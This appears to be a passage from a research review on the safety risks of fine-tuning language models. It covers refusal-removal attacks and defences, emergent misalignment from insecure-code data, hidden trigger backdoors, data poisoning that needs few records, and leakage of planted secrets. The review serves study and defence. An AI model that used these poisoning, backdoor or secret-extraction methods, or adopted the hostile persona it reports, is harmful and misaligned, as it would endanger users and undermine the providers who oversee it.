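Surgery reduced the harmful-response rate at every share of harmful data tested, from 0 to 20%. After training on clean maths data, the rate was 5.5% with Surgery and 15.1% with ordinary fine-tuning. Accuracy on Qwen2.5 14B fell by one percentage point. But the method depends on careful training settings. With a learning rate ten times higher, meaning larger weight changes at each step, the harmful-response rate was 23.3% and maths accuracy collapsed to 6.2%. Accuracy also collapsed with ordinary fine-tuning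 at that setting, so no customer would want either model.

The evidence that Surgery works is stronger than the evidence for the paper's explanation of why it works. In models trained with an earlier defence, the number of heads with a positive d_h rose only from 553 to 580 as the share of harmful data rose from 0 to 50%. The paper also reports in one place that switching off such heads increased harmfulness and in another that it reduced it.

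### Repairing the finished model

A provider can also let the customer's job run normally and restore refusals afterwards. Zhang and colleagues did this by training the fine-tuned model on a single example, a harmful request paired with a refusal, which they chose from 256 candidates.

On Llama 3.1 8B, the repair reduced the harmful-response rate to zero after every kind of fine-tuning tested. Training on harmless dialogue summaries, for example, had raised the rate from 1.5% to 30.9% before the repair, which left the summary score at 71.3. The repair also worked when the customer's data contained a harmful answer to the same question that the repair used. On Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, it only returned the harmful-response rate to around its original level or slightly below. After training on the summaries and then being repaired, Mistral still fulfilled 18.5% of harmful requests, compared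 with 23.6% before any fine-tuning.

One example can be enough because different refusals change the weights in much the same way. The researchers split the gradient from a refusal into independent directions with strengths σ₁, σ₂ and so on, from strongest to weakest, and calculated the share held by the strongest k:

E(k) = (σ₁² + … + σₖ²) / (σ₁² + σ₂² + …)

The 20 strongest directions held 86% to 95% of the total, depending on the model. The main directions for a single general refusal overlapped heavily with those for the average of the full safety set, at 0.75 to 0.94 on a scale where 1 means identical. The choice of example still matters. On a Llama 2 model with a harmful-response rate of 95.2%, a general refusal about bypassing security reduced the rate to zero, but one about malware reduced it only to 16.4%. Adding more safety examples brought little benefit and began to reduce task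 performance.

The repair also worked on GPT-4.1, a commercial hosted model. Training on database queries had raised the model's harmful-response rate, and the repair brought it back to zero while lowering the database task score by only 0.2 points. The team used ten safety examples because OpenAI's service required at least that many. They worked as ordinary customers, so an honest customer could make the same repair without the provider's help. If a customer wanted the refusals gone, the provider would have to run the repair.

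### How far the results carry over

Several groups have tested Lisa, an older defence, so their results can be compared. Lisa alternates between training on safety examples and on the customer's data while limiting how far the weights can move. When Alssum and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B to classify film reviews with 10% harmful data, Lisa cut the harmful-response rate from 78.3% to 6.6%. Li and colleagues used the same task and about the same share of harmful data on Llama 3.2 3B, and the rate fell only from 89.0% to 78.5%. They used a smaller model and made 20 passes through the data instead of three, but it is unclear whether either difference caused the weaker result, and a provider could not have predicted it from the first study.

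Li and colleagues also retested SaLoRA, which confines an adapter's changes to directions that should not affect refusals. It preserved refusals during ordinary Alpaca training, but they were not at risk there even without it. When 5% of the training data was harmful, Llama complied with 84% of harmful requests with SaLoRA and 96% without it.

Repairing a model after training does not always disable a trigger. In the one-example experiments, the trigger planted in Llama 3.1 8B stopped working after the repair. Li and colleagues tried to remove a different trigger by training on 50 refusals. With the trigger present, the rate of compliance with harmful requests fell from 56% to 6% on Qwen3 4B but rose from 82% to 88% on Llama 3.2 3B. Without the trigger, Llama 3.2 3B complied with none of the harmful requests.

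The survey's wider experiments paired attacks and defences from before, during and after fine-tuning. Defences built for one phase rarely stopped attacks from another, and how well they worked depended on the model's design and its earlier refusal training. A defence can also make a different kind of attack stronger. On a one-billion-weight Llama model, Vaccine, which hardens a model before fine-tuning, raised the success rate of one attack from 20.7% to 40.0%. That attack plants a trigger by editing the model's weights directly. Customers of a hosted service cannot do this, but a provider that builds its service on a downloaded model could inherit such a trigger.

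The harmful data in most of these tests was also easier to defend against than a real customer's might be. Antibody and Surgery both use a set of known harmful examples, and in the main experiments these came from the same public collection as the attack, BeaverTails. Nguyen and colleagues kept their sets separate, and warned that the examples for defence, attack and testing overlap in the version of BeaverTails used by several earlier studies. Surgery used that version, so its main result may look better than it should. However, Surgery also reduced harmful answers on two other sets of harmful requests, to 9.5% and 13.0%, compared with 28.8% and 30.9% after ordinary fine-tuning.

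Combining defences from different phases looks more promising than relying on one. Nguyen and colleagues prepared Llama 2 7B with Booster, which makes a model slower to learn from harmful data, and then fine-tuned it with Lisa. When 20% of the fine-tuning data was harmful, the harmful-response rate across three tasks averaged 13.1% with Booster alone, 16.6% with Lisa alone and 1.8% with both. The attack again used openly harmful data from BeaverTails, so the experiment does not show whether the combination would also prevent the damage from harmless datasets.

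## Insecure code and hidden triggers: small datasets with wide effects

A model that has lost its refusals does harm mainly when someone asks it to, but fine-tuning can also make a model give hostile or dangerous answers to ordinary questions. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered this effect by accident in early 2025 and named it emergent misalignment because the training data contained no examples of the broad misbehaviour.

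### The insecure-code experiment

Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main models, through the company's own service. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025), they used 6,000 examples. Each paired a programming request, such as writing a function to copy a file, with code that had a security flaw. Nothing in the examples mentioned the flaws.

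The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code, as expected. When the researchers asked it to rate its own alignment with human values out of 100, it answered 40, so they tested it on other subjects. It refused an openly harmful request, but when asked open questions about its wishes or what to do when bored, it sometimes wrote that AI should enslave humans, praised Nazis or recommended things that could kill the user.

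Such answers made up 20% of replies to eight selected questions and 5.9% of replies to a larger set of 48, while the original GPT-4o almost never gave them. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the team picked the eight questions after seeing interesting answers to them, but fixed the larger set in advance. The lower figure is therefore the better estimate.

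The effect also needs far more data than removing refusals does. Ten openly harmful examples were enough to remove most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals, but The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler* reports that models trained on only 500 different examples of flawed code showed little misalignment. However, a file of flawed code looks much less suspicious than openly harmful examples do.

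### What the controls rule out

The researchers trained one comparison model on the same requests but with secure code as the replies. It showed no broad misalignment, so neither fine-tuning in general nor training on programming requests explains the result.

In a second comparison, Betley and colleagues kept the insecure replies but changed the requests so that users asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching. This model also behaved normally on the test questions. The training loss counts only the tokens in the reply, so both insecure datasets trained the model to produce the same text, and the difference in behavior must come from the requests. The researchers suggested that giving someone flawed code implies bad intentions when the user is unsuspecting, but not when a teacher has asked for it.

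They also compared the insecure-code model with one that they had fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests. The insecure-code model refused such requests much more often, yet gave more misaligned answers to ordinary questions. Losing refusals and becoming misaligned are therefore separate problems. Schreiber and Goldstein found the same when they repeated the experiment on GPT-4o:

| Test | Original GPT-4o | Trained on secure code | Trained on insecure code |
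|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 99.0% | 99.0% | 98.1% |
| Accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common falsehoods | 75.5% | 83.0% | 63.5% |
| Accuracy on a deception test | 51.4% | 50.0% | 26.9% |
| Misaligned answers to the eight questions | not reported | 0.2% | 7.5% |

A provider that tested only refusals would have passed the insecure-code model.

In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found that the teaching dataset used as a control can also cause misalignment. They trained the newer GPT-4.1 on it, and the model behaved normally on the standard questions. When they reworded the questions to resemble the training requests, 7.1% of its answers were misaligned. Models trained on secure code gave almost no misaligned answers with either wording. For GPT-4o trained on the teaching data, the rate with the new wording was only 0.3%, so a stated good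 purpose seems to prevent the effect in some models and partly hide it in others.

### Misbehaviour that depends on a trigger

Betley and colleagues also trained a model to write insecure code only when a trigger appeared in the request. About 0.1% of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned without the trigger, but adding the trigger raised the rate above that of the model trained only on insecure code.

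An ordinary safety test misses this misalignment because its questions don't contain the trigger. Asking more questions barely helps, because at a rate of 0.1%, a thousand questions would produce about one misaligned answer, which a tester could easily dismiss as a fluke. The trigger is also hard to guess. Li and colleagues note that triggers now include topics and styles of text as well as particular words.

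Such a trigger can also arise unintentionally. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and harmless chat conversations. On standard questions, fewer than 0.4% of answers were misaligned for every mixture, even when 90% of the data was insecure code. When the researchers added an instruction to format the answer somewhat like code, the rate rose to 22.3% for the model trained on 20% insecure code and 25.0% for the one trained on 90%. For GPT-4.1, the corresponding rates were 31.2% and 43.3%.

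Honest customers usually fine-tune a model on the kind of input they expect it to receive, so their real queries may contain the cues that a general safety test leaves out. Running the safety questions in the customer's own prompt format would be an easy way to catch some of these cases, but it would not reveal a trigger that an attacker had chosen.

### The persona explanation

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, OpenAI's Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) looked for the cause inside the model. They reproduced the effect with 6,000 insecure-code examples and 44 test questions. Fine-tuning on wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects caused even more misalignment than fine-tuning on insecure code.

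The team used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activations down into features. Each feature is a direction in the activations that tends to respond to a particular kind of text. Out of 2.1 million features in GPT-4o's middle layer, the researchers picked the 1,000 whose activity on the test questions rose most after fine-tuning. They then changed the strength of each one directly:

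a′ = a + s·d

Here a is the model's activation at a token, d is the feature's direction and s is the strength of the change. If a feature contributes to misalignment, a positive s should cause misaligned answers in the original GPT-4o, and a negative s should reduce them in the fine-tuned model. The researchers narrowed the list to ten features that had both effects. The most influential, which they called the "toxic persona" feature, responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. Several others respond to sarcasm or satirical bad advice.

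Their explanation is that a model learns to imitate many kinds of characters from its original training text. Fine-tuning on flawed replies strengthens a malicious character because this makes such replies more probable, which lowers the loss on the customer's examples. But in the original text such characters also lie, threaten people and give dangerous advice, so those behaviours become more probable too. Refusal training seems to have little effect on this, since a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had never trained to refuse became about as misaligned after the same fine-tuning.

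Later work on other models supports this account. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports similar features in four open models. Strengthening individual features in normal models produced misalignment rates of up to 62%, and adjusting them in misaligned models brought the rates almost back to normal. The researchers searched a million web documents for the likely origin of these features and mostly found stories about villains and domination.

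These experiments are strong evidence that the features influence behaviour, but they don't fully explain why the model learns something so broad when it could lower its loss by learning only to write insecure code. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes one proposed answer, that the broad solution is more stable and reaches a lower loss than the narrow one. Other researchers emphasise the intention that the data implies, or details of the training process. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) argues that nobody can yet choose between these accounts, because each rests on different models, data and training settings.

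### How much harmless data restores normal behaviour

Wang and colleagues continued training their misaligned GPT-4o on secure code. Between 120 and 200 examples (the paper gives both figures) eliminated nearly all misaligned answers. Training on correct health advice instead worked almost as well, leaving 0.5% of answers misaligned. However, that model remained more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code.

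So little data may not remove the problem completely. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a handful of good examples also seemed to cure misaligned models, but the researchers traced most of this apparent improvement to differences in the length of the replies. Dubiński and colleagues gave a misaligned GPT-4o as many as 10,000 harmless examples. Its answers to the standard questions were then almost all normal, but with the code-like instruction 0.41% were still misaligned, about ten times the rate without it. Most customers would probably never notice such a low rate. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reviews other published remedies and finds that several suppress the misbehaviour without removing it.

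Wang and colleagues also found a possible early warning of misalignment. When only 5% of a dataset was insecure code or wrong health advice, the toxic persona feature was clearly more active, even though the model still scored zero on the misalignment test. Measuring this requires access to the model's activations, which a provider has but a customer of a hosted service does not.

### Replications and failures to replicate

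The effect is less universal than the first reports suggested. Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open models on secure and insecure code, and ran the experiment twice for nearly all of them. Insecure code made only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B clearly more misaligned both times, and three others once. The two models affected both times were among the largest tested, with 671 and 235 billion weights, and the effect tended to grow with size across the open models and GPT-4o. But so few models were affected that it is hard to separate the role of size from other differences between them.

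Insecure code may be a weak cause of misalignment. When Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 models on reckless medical advice instead, all of them became misaligned on the main test. Some of this misalignment was learned directly from the training data, since the test includes questions about human safety. But seven of the 12 models also became less truthful on general questions, which the medical data had not directly taught them to do.

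The same experiments suggest that training for too long makes the problem worse. The models usually learned to write insecure code before they became misaligned. In five of the seven runs with misalignment, the researchers could avoid it by stopping early and still keep at least 90% of what the model had learned about the task. They could not stop early with GPT-4o because OpenAI's service gave them only the finished model, so they cut the learning rate to 3% of the default. This removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance.

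Early stopping does not always prevent misalignment completely. Under prompts designed to bring out misbehaviour, the early-stopped Qwen model did about as badly as the fully trained one, although the early-stopped DeepSeek model did about as well as its secure-code counterpart. *An Emergent Mirage* also found that small changes to the training data could determine whether misalignment appeared at all. A provider would therefore have trouble predicting the effect from the dataset, and a clean result on one model is little evidence of how another will behave. The models in Schreiber and Goldstein's study came out in 2024 and 2025, as did GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, so these results may not carry over to models released in 2026.

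### An outsider with a few records

In all these experiments one party controlled the whole dataset. An outsider who can only slip some records into an honest customer's data has less influence. However, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that a larger dataset mostly does not dilute the attack.

The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on datasets of about 1,000 to 100,000 records. Each poisoned record contained a harmful request with a trigger, followed by a compliant answer. For every poisoned record, the dataset also included a harmful request without the trigger, followed by a refusal. The attack succeeded when the model complied with new harmful requests that contained the trigger.

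Success depended on the number of poisoned records and hardly at all on their share of the data. The researchers summarised the Llama results with a formula:

S = 0.86 × n^(−q), with q = 0.86^k

S is the success rate, n the number of records and k the number of poisoned ones. As k grows, q shrinks towards zero and n matters less. The formula predicts that an 80% success rate requires about 30 poisoned records among 1,000, 32 among 10,000 and 34 among 100,000. It is only a rough summary, since its predicted success rate can never exceed 86%, while one of the poisoned models complied with 96% of triggered requests. The researchers also warn that other formulas could fit the data.

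The pattern may occur because harmless records almost never contain the trigger, so training on them does little to undo what the model has learned about it.

Souly and colleagues then repeated the test on GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's service. One version used a harmless stand-in for an attack, in which the model switched from English to German when the trigger appeared. The success rate passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned records, whether the dataset held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 records. For compliance with harmful requests, the number of poisoned records again mattered more than their share of the dataset, but GPT-3.5 Turbo needed more of them than Llama did.

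The required number of poisoned records is constant only if the training settings stay the same. With 1,000 records, it rose from 20 to 90 as the researchers reduced the learning rate to a sixteenth of its original value. The order of the records also matters. When all the poisoned records came at the start of Llama's training, a long run of harmless data afterwards brought the attack's success rate close to zero. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 corrective examples brought the success rate of the German switch below 30%, but a customer under attack would not know which behaviour to correct, as the researchers did.

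The poisoned models showed little sign of the change. The Llama model that complied with 96% of triggered requests was trained on 1,000 records, 100 of them poisoned. It refused every harmful request without the trigger and 93% of those with a similar but incorrect trigger. It also scored higher on general knowledge and reasoning tests than a model fine-tuned without poisoned records, so a customer who checked its ordinary performance would have had no reason to suspect it.

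### What a fixed number means for spot checks

Suppose that a reviewer reads 100 records chosen at random. The chance that the sample includes at least one poisoned record is approximately

P = 1 − (1 − k/n)^m

where m is the number of records the reviewer reads. The table uses the 50 and 90 records from the GPT-3.5 Turbo experiment.

| Records in dataset | Share if 50 are poisoned | Share if 90 are poisoned | Chance of seeing one of 50 | Chance of seeing one of 90 |
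|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5% | 9% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 10,000 | 0.5% | 0.9% | 39% | 60% |
| 100,000 | 0.05% | 0.09% | 5% | 9% |

A random sample of fixed size that almost always catches poisoned records in a small dataset will nearly always miss the same number of them in a large one, even though the attack is about equally effective on both. To have a 95% chance of drawing at least one of 90 poisoned records among 100,000, a reviewer would have to read about 3,300. Percentage limits are unsafe for the same reason. A limit of 0.1% bad records would allow all 90.

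A reviewer who samples the data must also recognise a harmful record when it appears. An openly harmful answer is easy to recognise, and an automated filter that reads every record could find it without sampling. A subtle flaw in code is much harder to spot. Customers who collect data from strangers could also limit how many records they accept from any one source, since an outsider needs dozens of records for an attack to work.

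Checking every record still has a weakness, because a record's effect can depend on the rest of the dataset. In *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained a small open model on examples of cheating at programming tasks, all carrying a special instruction. After training on these examples alone, about 7% of the model's answers were misaligned, much as before training. The researchers then added clean examples with an ordinary instruction until only 20% of the data was poisoned. The new model gave misaligned answers 16% of the time when tested with the special instruction, but the rate with an ordinary instruction did not change.

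They explain this with a simple regression model, which in its most basic form is

misbehaviour = a × task + b × trigger

In the poisoned examples, the task and the trigger always appear together, so the data don't determine how much each contributes to the misbehaviour, and training tends to link it to the task. The clean examples contain the task without the trigger or the misbehaviour, which shifts the link to the trigger. The model then misbehaves whenever the trigger appears, including on unrelated questions. Clarke and colleagues have shown this only in small models with datasets built for the purpose. If it also happens in larger models, a provider could examine a customer's poisoned records separately, find that they have almost no effect, and still end up with a model that contains a working trigger.

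## OpenAI's 2026 experiments with planted secrets

A fine-tuned model can end up leaking secrets in three ways. A customer may leave passwords, access keys or personal details in the training file by mistake. An insider may put secrets there on purpose, using the model to smuggle out data that would be hard to copy elsewhere unnoticed. An outsider whose records end up in the dataset may plant some that make other people's records easier to recover.

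A memorised password poses little risk if everyone who can query the model already has access to the training data. A fine-tuned model can also reproduce text that its base model had already memorised, and checking the customer's file would not reveal that text.

### Planted records that expose other records

Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues (2022) gave early evidence in *Truth Serum* that planted records can expose other people's data. They trained small versions of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on Wikipedia text to which they had added random six-digit numbers. Without planted sentences, an attacker who knew the text before a number and ranked all million possibilities needed a median of 9,018 guesses to find it. With 64 planted sentences, about 0.3% of the dataset, the median fell to 230. In the second case, the attacker could also choose the text before the number, which few outsiders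 could do.

The same paper mentions earlier work in which someone who controls the training code hides data in the model. On a hosted service, the provider runs that code, so an insider at the customer can choose only the data and a few settings.

Planted records also work on larger models. In *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, Furukawa and Oprea (2026) tested whether one of many contributors to a company's training data could recover the others' questions by querying the finished model. Planting 50 examples alongside 5,040 genuine ones raised the share of questions recovered almost word for word from 2.38% to 8.84% on Qwen2.5 14B. On Llama 3.1 8B, with a different dataset, the share rose from 1.90% to 5.85%. The main experiments trained the models on the questions as well as the replies, so these rates may not carry over to services that train only on replies.

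An attacker who targets particular secrets may do better. *Loss Landscape Poisoning* (2026) reports that planted data raised the leakage of 100 chosen secrets to as much as 100%, with no measurable loss of the models' general ability. Training ran for 20 passes through the data, more than many customers would choose.

Li and colleagues object that an attacker can rarely write into a company's strictly curated private dataset. The threat is therefore greatest for customers who crowdsource their examples or train on logs of what strangers wrote.

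### Canaries and exposure

Accidental leaks are hard to study because a company seldom knows which of its records a model has memorised. Researchers therefore add canaries, which are made-up records containing known secrets, to the training data and test whether the finished model reveals the secrets. In October 2026, OpenAI's Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues published *Unmasking the Secret Code*, which used canaries to study what makes a fine-tuned model memorise a secret.

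In their text experiments each secret was a four-digit code, so there were 10,000 candidates. The researchers gave the model the rest of the record without the code, calculated the probability it assigned to each candidate, and ranked the candidates. They then calculated a score called exposure:

exposure = log₂ N − log₂ r

Here N is the number of candidates and r is the rank of the true code. If the true code ranks first, exposure is 13.29 − 0 = 13.29 bits, the maximum. If it ranks 100th, exposure is 13.29 − 6.64, or about 6.64 bits. A model that contains no information about the code would typically rank it near the middle, at about 5,000th, which gives an exposure of about 1 bit. Each additional bit halves the number of guesses an attacker needs.

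High exposure does not guarantee that the model will output the secret. The ranking compares only candidates in the right format. When a model writes a reply, it chooses each token from its whole vocabulary and can make a mistake at any token. In a test on models that read screenshots, Qwen2.5-VL-32B ranked the true code first among 20,000 candidates in 199 of 216 cases, but wrote it in only 73.

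Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, also found that exposure only weakly predicts whether a model will reveal a secret. In pairs of secrets where the model revealed one but not the other, the revealed secret had higher exposure only about 69% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Exposure still matters when an attacker can see the model's probabilities or try many guesses, because such an attacker doesn't need the model to write out the secret.

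### Codes the model can copy and codes it must memorise

Schwarzschild and colleagues ran their main text experiments on GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, with a dataset of bank customers' questions labelled by intent. Each of the 64 canaries was a customer question with an invented name and reference code, and the target reply contained the label, the name and the code. In one version the input also showed the code, and in the other the word "redacted" replaced it.

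Each run made a single pass over 10,003 examples, with canaries replacing ordinary questions to keep the total constant. Fine-tuning without canaries raised the model's accuracy from 56.1% to 93.1%, so a real customer might reasonably train for this task.

After training, the researchers hid the code in both versions and measured exposure. When the code had appeared in the input during training, median exposure was 1.18, close to chance, even after 64 appearances of each canary. When the code had not appeared in the input, median exposure was 3.95 after four appearances, 8.90 after eight and 13.29, the ceiling, after 16.

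The low figure for GPT-OSS-20B comes from a single set of canaries, but the team found the same contrast in other models and tasks. The table gives median exposure with the code hidden.

| Model and task | Code visible in training input | Code removed from training input | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, bank questions | 1.18 after 64 appearances | 13.29 after 16 | 13.29 |
| Qwen3-14B, financial questions | 0.87 after 512 appearances | 13.29 after 32 | 13.29 |
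| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, screenshots | 1.39 after 128 appearances | 14.29 after 4 | 14.29 |

The reason may be that when the input contains the code, the model can give the right digits a high probability by copying them, which leaves little loss for training the model to store the code in its weights. If the code is missing, the model can lower the loss only by linking the code to something else in the record, such as the customer's name. A further test supports this explanation: when the researchers put a different code in the input, the GPT-OSS-20B models trained on visible codes copied the new code every time.

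Inputs that contained the code in a disguised form, such as binary, usually produced exposure between these extremes. They also widened the gap between exposure and output. After 16 appearances in binary form, InternVL3-8B, another model that reads screenshots, reached the median ceiling of 14.29, but it wrote out none of the codes when the researchers hid the binary version.

### Repetition, timing and other canaries

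When the input lacked the code, exposure rose with the number of appearances, sometimes abruptly. On the financial questions, Qwen3-14B's median exposure was 2.46 after 16 appearances and 13.29 after 32. The number of appearances needed also differed between models, so a count that is safe for one model may not be safe for another.

The effect of a canary's position in training depended on the learning-rate schedule. The researchers showed GPT-OSS-20B each canary eight times, all in the first, middle or last fifth of training. With a constant learning rate, median exposure rose from 3.68 for early canaries to 8.74 for middle ones and 13.29 for late ones. With a learning rate that fell towards zero, it dropped from 8.76 for early canaries to 8.16 for middle ones and 1.32 for late ones. Late examples cause only small weight changes when the learning rate is near zero, which probably explains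 much of the reversal, although the two schedules also had different peak rates. A customer who does not know the provider's schedule cannot tell which part of a file the model will memorise best.

A canary's exposure also depended on the other canaries in the run. For GPT-OSS-20B, canaries that appeared four times had a median exposure of 3.36 when all the canaries appeared four times, but 13.29 when others in the same run appeared up to 64 times. The total number of canary examples also rose from 256 to 1,856, so the comparison doesn't isolate the influence of one canary on another.

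A cleaner experiment on Qwen3-4B kept the number of canaries fixed and moved one group from after the tested canaries to before them. Exposure rose for 86% of the tested canaries. The median rise was 4.77 bits, which cuts the number of guesses needed to find a canary by a factor of about 27. The cause is unclear. In a single run, 512 different canaries that appeared once each did not raise exposure, which is some evidence against the explanation that earlier canaries only taught the model the format.

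These interactions may be weaker when secrets make up less of the data. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) ran ten experiments at once while training models from scratch and found negligible interactions between them. Planted material made up 1.8% of their training data, compared with about 19% in the GPT-OSS-20B runs with mixed repetition. Their other results agree with OpenAI's. One kind of canary had twice the measured risk when it appeared 16 times rather than once, and data seen later in training left stronger traces.

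### Cleaning only half of a conversation

The difference between visible and removed codes has a practical implication that Schwarzschild and colleagues did not test. Suppose a company uses a program to mask sensitive text in its customers' messages but not in its staff's replies. The model could have copied an account number from a customer's message into the reply, but once the number is masked in the message, the model has to memorise it to reproduce it. Masking only the customers' messages may therefore raise the risk that the company wanted to reduce.

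The same structure can arise without a scrubber. If an employee looks up a reference number in another system and puts it in a reply, the number appears in the reply but not in the customer's message. Such replies deserve the closest check before an upload.

Cleaning only the replies is probably safer but may not be enough. In *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026) studied personal data that appeared in the inputs but never in the target replies. They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B to write follow-up plans from 26,306 German hospital discharge summaries. They then gave the model the text before a patient's or other person's name, and the name's first letter.

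The original model completed 25 names correctly, and the fine-tuned model completed about 46 on average. But the number of distinct names hardly changed, going from 15 to 14. On Llama 3.1 8B, the total number of correct completions fell from 83 to 48 after fine-tuning. Some of these completions must be guesses, since the original models had never trained on the hospital's records. The experiment shows that a model can output secrets that appear in the inputs, but it is weaker evidence that the model learned them from fine-tuning. Customers also lose whatever protection the inputs had if they choose to train on the whole conversation.

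A customer can test its own setup by adding canaries that resemble its real records, then querying the finished model for them. Schwarzschild and colleagues advise testing with the secret visible, hidden, and replaced by another, because a model that answers correctly while the secret is visible may only be copying it. They also warn that a low result in one setup is little evidence about another, and that a more inventive attacker might recover codes their queries missed.

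### Scanning for secrets

If a scanner removes every copy of a secret from a file, training on that file cannot put the secret into the model, whatever training method the provider uses. Scanning works best on secrets with a regular format, such as email addresses, phone numbers and many access keys. Names are harder to find because they follow no fixed pattern. To find the personal data in the discharge summaries, Szep and colleagues combined pattern matching with a language model and manual checks, which is more work than many customers will do.

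Scanning is much less effective against planted records, since these need not contain anything secret. Furukawa and Oprea tried several methods of finding their planted examples. The best missed most of them and scored 0.378 out of 1 on F1, which combines the share of planted examples a filter finds with the share of its alarms that are correct.

### Removing duplicates

Noor and colleagues measured how often a secret must appear before a model reveals it. They added 800 email addresses and phone numbers to about 75,000 ordinary examples, repeating each between one and 50 times, and trained adapters on four small models. They then gave each model the text that came before a secret and checked whether it produced the secret. The table shows the share of secrets recovered after ordinary training.

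| Copies of each secret | Llama 3.2 1B | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 3 1B | VaultGemma 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0.8% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 0.2% | 9.1% | 0% | 0% |
| 5 | 16.4% | 46.9% | 0% | 0% |
| 10 | 64.4% | 88.1% | 1.1% | 0% |
| 20 | 94.7% | 94.0% | 7.7% | 6.3% |
| 50 | 100% | 100% | 61.7% | 45.8% |

The test had used different secrets for each number of copies, so the team repeated it on Gemma 2 using the same 50 secrets each time. Recovery rose from 0% with one copy to 98% with 50 copies, which confirms that repetition itself caused the increase.

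Cutting every secret to one copy would have prevented nearly all the leakage in this experiment, but it would have been less effective under other training settings. When the researchers used the settings that gave each model its best task performance, Gemma 2 revealed 7.4% of the secrets that appeared once and Gemma 3 revealed 29.8%, although the Gemma 3 figure varied widely between runs.

Removing duplicate records can also miss duplicate secrets. One customer's phone number may appear in a dozen different conversations, so the check has to compare the secrets themselves. Removing duplicates also doesn't prevent repetition from multiple passes through the data, since a job with ten passes trains on every record ten times.

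When secrets differ in other ways, the number of copies poorly predicts which ones will leak. In the discharge summaries, a name's frequency explained less than 24% of the variation in how often the model produced it. Some of the most frequent personal data appeared in document headers, and the model memorised it only when the learning rate was about ten times higher. Szep and colleagues suggest that the surrounding text and its usefulness for the task matter more than frequency.

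### Differentially private training

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can change the result of training. *Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) gives the standard definition. A training procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

for all datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and for every set S of possible results. Smaller values of ε and δ give stronger protection.

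Suppose one record contains a random four-digit code and an attacker gets one guess. If the model never trained on that record, the guess has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being right. At ε = 5, e^ε is about 148, so training on the record can raise that chance to at most about 1.5%, plus δ. This limit holds whatever the attacker does with the finished model and, as Tramèr and colleagues point out, even if someone has planted records in the dataset.

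The guarantee weakens quickly if the secret appears more than once. With k copies, D and D′ differ in k records, and applying the definition k times gives

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^(kε) × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ(1 + e^ε + … + e^((k−1)ε))

At ε = 5, two copies raise the multiplier from 148 to about 22,000. Multiplying 22,000 by 1 in 10,000 gives more than 1, so the guarantee no longer rules out an attacker who always guesses the code correctly. Customers therefore need to remove duplicates even if the training is differentially private. An insider who can repeat a record at will can also make the guarantee meaningless.

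The usual way to train with differential privacy is to replace the average gradient of a batch with

g̃ = (1/B) × (Σᵢ gᵢ × min(1, C/‖gᵢ‖) + z)

where B is the number of examples in the batch, gᵢ is the gradient from example i, ‖gᵢ‖ is its length, C is a limit on that length, and z is random noise. Clipping shortens any gradient longer than C, so a gradient four times the limit shrinks to a quarter of its length. The noise then hides what remains of any single example's influence. Both steps happen inside the training run, so on a hosted service only the provider can add them.

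Noor and colleagues tested clipping with and without noise. Clipping alone cut Llama's leakage at ten copies from 64.4% to 2.2% without reducing accuracy, but at 50 copies the model still leaked every secret. On Gemma 3, clipping raised leakage at 50 copies from 61.7% to 83.3%. With noise added at ε = 5, the researchers recovered no secrets in 9,600 attempts across all four models, even at 50 copies. They also recovered none when they sampled ten replies for each secret. The formal guarantee provides no meaningful protection at 50 copies, so a better attack than the ones they tried might still succeed.

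The noise reduced accuracy on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, from 86.5% to 73.8% for Gemma 2 and from 78.8% to 47.4% for Llama. VaultGemma fell from 54.1% to 32.4%, about what guessing among the three possible answers would give. Choosing better training settings for each model recovered some of the loss for some models. Gemma 3 lost 8 points instead of 17, but Llama still lost 32. *What Hard Tokens Reveal* (2026) reports that differentially private fine-tuning lowered GPT-2's accuracy on four sets of medical questions by 7.2% to 32.5%.

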